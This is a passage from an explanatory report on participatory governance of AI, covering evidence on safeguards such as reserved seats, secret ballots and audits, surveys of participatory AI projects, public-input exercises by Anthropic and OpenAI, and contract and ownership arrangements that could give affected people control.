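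This amounts to capture, whether or not anyone intended it. The county published far more about its tool than most agencies do, and commissioned outside evaluations. But the questions in those evaluations were mostly the county's own, about accuracy, workload and consistency.

Researchers who design a process have similar influence. *Taking 'participatory' in participatory modelling seriously* (Maru, Alexandridis and Perez, 2009) reports results from 18 of the companion-modelling projects that the Protocol of Canberra was designed to evaluate. In 94 per cent of these projects, participants acknowledged that the methods came from the designers. In the same share, people felt afterwards that potentially important participants had been left out. Yet only three projects (17 per cent) included a complaint that the designers had manipulated the outcome, and most participants were enthusiastic.

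Outright manipulation therefore seems to have been rarer than critics feared. But participants can object only to steering that they notice.

An experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe gives more direct evidence. In 2004 the country held public meetings on how to spend its expected oil money, and the organisers randomly assigned a discussion leader to each group. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu, 2006) found that groups reached noticeably different conclusions depending on who led them. Because the assignment was random, the leaders must have caused much of the difference. A developer who sends the same facilitator to every workshop could easily mistake that person's influence for a consensus among participants.

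### Which safeguards have worked?

Reserving seats for an affected group has some of the best evidence behind it. India reserves a third of village council head posts for women, and chose the villages at random. *Women as Policy Makers* (Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo, 2004) compared 265 councils in two states and found that those with a reserved post invested more in what local women had asked for, above all drinking water. The post carried power over a budget, which a place on an advisory panel does not.

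Affected people are less likely to speak up when they have only a single seat on a committee. Bina Agarwal (2010) studied 135 community forestry groups in India and Nepal and found that women were more likely to attend and speak up when they made up a quarter to a third of the executive committee. A child-welfare panel of 12 would therefore need at least three or four parents whom the tool had scored, and more if the panel votes by majority.

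Secret ballots can reduce local leaders' influence over a community's decisions. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov tested this in 250 Afghan villages that were choosing development projects. They randomly assigned villages to vote by secret ballot or hold consultation meetings. Leaders had more influence over the choice at the meetings, and villagers were happier with the results of the vote. Benjamin Olken (2010) ran a similar trial in 49 Indonesian villages. Direct votes made people much more satisfied, but the projects they chose were largely the same as those chosen at meetings. Perhaps the leaders there had not been distorting the choice much.

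Secrecy can also hide discrimination, as in the Swiss votes on citizenship. A panel can keep each member's vote secret and still publish its collective reasons. The secret vote protects a mother on the panel from pressure by her caseworker, and the published reasons give a court a basis for review.

Payment helps people to attend, though there is less evidence that it changes decisions. California normally pays jurors $15 a day. A San Francisco programme raised this to $100 for people on low incomes, and around four in five of those who took the money said they could not have served without it. These answers are self-reported but plausible, since few hourly workers can give up a week's wages. The Pittsburgh food charity's project paid its participants, but about a third still dropped out, so the number of sessions matters too.

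Independent funding lets affected people hire their own experts. The county's listed costs for developing its tool total $1,185,424 and cover the model, the technology and two evaluations. They include nothing for families' time or for an adviser who would answer to the families. By contrast, when Judge Thomas Berger led an inquiry into a gas pipeline through Canada's Mackenzie Valley in the 1970s, the government provided about C$1.8 million so that Indigenous organisations, environmental groups and others could hire staff and present evidence. Berger recommended a ten-year delay to settle land claims first. Without the funding, he would have heard much less evidence from the people who lived there, though one inquiry can't prove that the funding changed the result.

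Someone also has to check what the operator does after the meeting. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages and had engineers estimate what each road should have cost. Telling villages that government auditors would definitely check the accounts reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. Inviting more residents to the meetings that reviewed the spending had little effect on average. Anonymous comment forms helped when schools gave them out, but not when neighbourhood heads did. This is a reason to pay for an outside audit of an AI system's code and logs as well as a panel, and to let people complain without going through the agency.

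Rotation is the safeguard with the least direct evidence. New members are harder for an agency to win over, but they know less, and someone who can't be reappointed has less to lose by doing a bad job. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) compared audits of Brazilian mayors and found that those who could stand for re-election misused 27 per cent less money than those who couldn't. A mayor has far more to steal than a panel member, so the danger for a panel is more likely to be neglect. Staggered terms would be a reasonable compromise, because if a third of the parents left each year, the other two thirds would still remember what the agency had promised.

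## How much control have AI developers given to affected people so far?

Reserved seats and secret ballots only matter if the representatives they produce have some power over the system. Researchers who call their AI projects participatory have rarely given participants much power. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed 80 papers about designing AI systems with stakeholders and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects.

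| What stakeholders could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Comment on the type of model, its features, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Of the 68 that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Another interviewee's team started with the people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit.

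The last row is zero almost by definition. All 80 teams had set out to build an AI system, and a team whose participants persuaded it not to would have had no design to write up. So the zero doesn't show that affected people never want to refuse a system or never succeed in refusing one.

### Why a later survey looks more hopeful

Mushkani classified 39 of his 131 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultations. The large apparent increase in affected people's power between 2023 and 2026 probably comes mostly from how the two surveys chose and classified their projects.

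For their 2023 survey, Delgado and colleagues searched computing conferences for papers that described participatory methods, however modest. For his 2026 survey, Mushkani excluded user testing that gave people no documented influence over decisions, and added cases to cover more kinds of governance, such as public registers of algorithms. If a housing office asked 50 tenants what colour its app should be, the project could appear in the 2023 survey but not in the 2026 one.

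The categories also measure different things. Delgado and colleagues graded how much power participants had over each part of a project, while "community-led" mainly describes who runs it. Five of Mushkani's records come from the website of Masakhane, a network of researchers who build tools for African languages. People who build a translation tool for their own language can have real control over it, but a benefit applicant neither builds nor uses the system that assesses the application. Mushkani found only three cases of co-governance, the category that sounds closest to a shared fisheries board.

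Both surveys rely heavily on what project teams chose to write about themselves. Mushkani graded the evidence for each project, giving 98 projects the top grade and 25 the lowest. But a well-documented workshop may still have changed nothing, and neither survey includes participants' own accounts of what changed.

Both surveys found little participation in the part of the work where developers set targets and weights. Mushkani found participation in problem formulation in 85 projects, governance in 72 and evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and model development in nine. Delgado and colleagues found that a tenth of projects let people comment on the model itself. The surveys used very different methods, so their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

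Neither survey can show how common participation is among AI systems in general, because both drew on projects that reported some. They leave out, for example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring model and consults nobody. Mushkani, who searched mainly in English and German, warns that his collection is not a census. The share of AI systems that give affected people any influence is presumably far lower than either survey suggests.

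### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Agencies can now use general-purpose language models instead of commissioning their own. When a benefits office uses one to summarise applications, it affects applicants who don't use the model themselves, and whose claims are only one of the many purposes the developer built it for. Some developers have asked the public how such models should behave.

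Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, such as "choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model judges which possible answers fit these principles better, and the developer uses those judgments to make such answers more likely. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) let members of the public write the list.

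The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and anything that a list of principles couldn't achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

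Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that agreed. The table shows two invented statements. As in the real vote, one group is nearly twice the size of the other.

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
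|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 |
| Statement Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.740 |

Statements needed a score of at least 0.723 to be included, so Y would pass and X would fail, although both have the same overall support. The researchers chose that threshold to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

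*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the scoring can block a statement that a large minority dislikes. But the scoring protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose 2 per cent of participants in each of two groups have been through a child-welfare investigation, and all of them reject a statement that 90 per cent of everyone else supports. Agreement in each group is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88 per cent. The score is 0.78, and the statement passes easily.

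### What the public's principles changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and people who chatted with both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

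These results are encouraging because they suggest that public input need not make a model less capable. But there was only one model for each constitution, so some of the difference in bias could be due to chance. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Participants never decided which principle should take priority when two conflict, which left that to the model.

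Anthropic used little of the public's contribution in its product. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it was using. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution written by its own staff, and it isn't clear how much of the public's contribution remains.

### OpenAI's surveys and its Model Spec

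In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of collecting public input on AI. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

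The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI chose the prompts and acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. Participants judged answers without reading the whole Spec, so they had little chance to object to principles that the prompts didn't cover.

Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. Some of the reviewers' worries were reasonable, such as whether a looser rule would allow large-scale political manipulation, which a person ranking one answer at a time has no reason to consider. But nobody took the final proposals back to the participants. OpenAI also stated that it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public had the least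 influence over the firmest rules. OpenAI added the accepted changes to the Spec but did not measure how they altered its models' behaviour.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described work on the Spec as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". The version published that October, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this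 chain of command essentially unchanged.

When a benefits office feeds an applicant's file into the model, the applicant has no place in that chain. The value of care still covers her, because it includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. That could help her if, for example, the model warns a clerk that a refusal letter omits the appeal deadline. But she can't instruct the model or invoke the Spec, and OpenAI can rewrite the passage about care without asking her.

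### Has any public exercise bound a developer?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had promised to adopt what its participants wanted, so both exercises were consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI, which involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, was also advisory.

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its rules and promised to follow the result if 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88 per cent of them opposed a set of changes that included ending the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1 per cent, and the company went ahead with the changes. Its promise meant very little because a binding result required about 300 million voters. Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations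 about the rules are only advice.

Recent proposals would move the decision outside the companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that launched a white paper in July 2026, wants community assemblies to feed into international negotiations. In practice, governance has been moving towards the companies. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a voluntary accord between AI companies and the White House, and a safety standards body that the companies are funding. It also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. An assembly could turn such opinions into detailed proposals, but developers could ignore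 those too unless a law or contract required them to act.

### One model, many places

Even a binding public vote would leave the problem that a general-purpose model serves communities with different priorities. A fisheries board governs one stretch of water, but the same model may help one town put its dampest homes first and another put its longest-waiting tenants first. Neither town is mistaken, and a national average of their views wouldn't suit either of them.

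A sample of the public is also a poor substitute for the people affected by a particular use of AI. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because their pilot produced poor data without this filter. The filter was sensible for a study of chatbots, but it may well have removed some of the people who already had the least influence, since many affected non-users have never chosen to use AI at all.

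Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that there is a "participatory ceiling" on how far communities can shape a model meant for nearly every purpose. One reason they give is that the companies that control these models have little incentive to share that control, especially when they aren't liable for what happens later. The other is that people's knowledge is about particular situations. A teacher, for example, can judge the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom much better than whether a model should value respect above clarity.

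The company that makes a model can give affected people less control over some decisions than over others. An operator can give the same model different instructions in each town, so towns that share a base model need not share an objective. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the developer of the application or its user writes those local instructions. The tenants would therefore need power over the housing office, whatever control they won from the company that made the model. But local instructions can't fix some faults. If a model handles a dialect badly, every town whose tenants speak it has the same problem.

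### Participation in layers

Suresh and colleagues propose spreading participation over three layers, named after the parts of a floor. The last column shows how their idea would apply to the repair queue if a language model read tenants' messages and graded the defects.

| Layer | What it contains | Who could take part | In the repair queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general-purpose model | The developer, with input from the public and from the other layers | The model that reads the messages |
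| Subfloor | Shared data, tests and rules for one field | Unions, charities, local governments, patients' groups | A national tenants' federation keeps test messages about damp in many dialects |
| Surface | One tool in one place | The people whom that tool affects | The town's tenants decide whether the office may use it, and with what weights |

Their most developed example is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. It may make more mistakes with some accents, and a single clinic has too few recordings to check. Patients' organisations could pool recordings from different communities, improve a shared model, and test it for known dangers, such as the neglect of Black mothers' symptoms. A clinic could then rely on those tests, while its own patients and staff decided whether they wanted the software used during appointments.

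The middle layer is the valuable part of the proposal because it saves every town from repeating the same work. If a good set of test messages costs £200,000, one housing office would never pay for it, but 50 offices could share it for £4,000 each. A national federation could also employ someone who understands the results, which a tenants' association usually can't afford.

But the three case studies are hypothetical, and the proposal depends on developers responding to what the other layers find. In their journalism example, Suresh and colleagues suggest one way to put pressure on developers. A single writer can't afford to sue over the use of her articles as training data, but a union could pool many writers' claims and negotiate a licence for all of them. Patients and tenants rarely own anything a developer needs so much, so they would have to rely on their clinic or housing office to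 threaten to buy from another developer.

### Owning the model

A community that owns a model doesn't have to persuade a developer to change it. Te Hiku Media, a small radio station, controls its Māori transcription software and the recordings used to train it. In 2019 New Zealand's government awarded the station NZ$13 million over seven years to develop language technology. This is a modest budget for a public service that a whole language community could use, though it is a lot for a station of that size.

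General-purpose models cost much more. More than a thousand researchers built BLOOM, an open language model covering 46 human languages, and released it in 2022. They trained it on a publicly owned supercomputer in France and estimated the computing cost at the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million, excluding volunteer labour. Commercial developers have since spent far more on each generation of models. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable models in 2025. A community can spend less by downloading a model with free weights and training it further on its own data, but Suresh and colleagues caution that the new version inherits the original's limitations, including its biases.

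Ownership works best when the community also uses the model, as Māori speakers do. It gives much less power to people who are affected by a model but don't use it, such as tenants, because their housing office can use a different one. The tenants could still run their own model on the office's repair records and publish the cases where the two models give different results. That would give them evidence for an objection but no veto.

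### Writing the conditions into the contract

A public agency has its greatest influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. In 2020 Amsterdam published standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems, which require suppliers to let the city audit the system and to give it enough information to explain decisions to residents. The clauses became a starting point for model contract terms that public buyers across the EU can choose to use. In the United States, San José helped found the GovAI Coalition, through which public agencies share contract terms and a standard fact sheet for suppliers to fill in. A company can refuse one small city's terms more easily than terms used by hundreds of agencies.

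These conditions mostly give rights to the agency. Amsterdam wrote demanding clauses and still went ahead with Smart Check after the Participation Council told it to stop. A contract would have to go further to give affected people control. For example, the housing office could require the supplier to run the tenants' tests before every update, give notice when it replaces the underlying model, and switch the system off if the tenants' panel validly suspends it.

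Paying affected people and an adviser needn't cost much compared with the system itself. Five per cent of the $1.19 million that Allegheny County listed for developing its child-welfare tool is about $59,000. That would pay 12 parents $100 per meeting for ten meetings ($12,000) and leave about $47,000 for an adviser. Suppliers might also charge more to accept the risk that their system is suspended, and some might not bid.

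| Arrangement | What affected people could control | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Tests for a whole field, and the local use | Unknown, but many operators could share it | The base model's developer need not respond |
| Community-owned model | The model, its data and its licence | Millions for a new model, much less to adapt one | An agency can use a different model |
| Contract conditions | Whatever the contract grants them | Possibly a small share of the system's price, plus higher bids | Someone must be able to enforce them |

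American law may also favour contracts over regulation. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that laws regulating the contents of the documents that set AI models' values raise problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A city buying software probably has more freedom, because it is only deciding what to pay for. But many offices get AI through an update to software they already have, which leaves no purchase to negotiate, so a city would need a rule that treats a major new AI feature as a new purchase.

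Enforcement is the hardest part because the tenants haven't signed the contract. If the supplier skips the tenants' tests and the office doesn't object, the tenants may be unable to take the supplier to court. Since 1999, English law has allowed a contract to give someone who isn't a party to it the right to enforce a particular term. Businesses commonly exclude this right, so the tenants' association would have to insist, before the office chose a supplier, that the office name the association in the contract.
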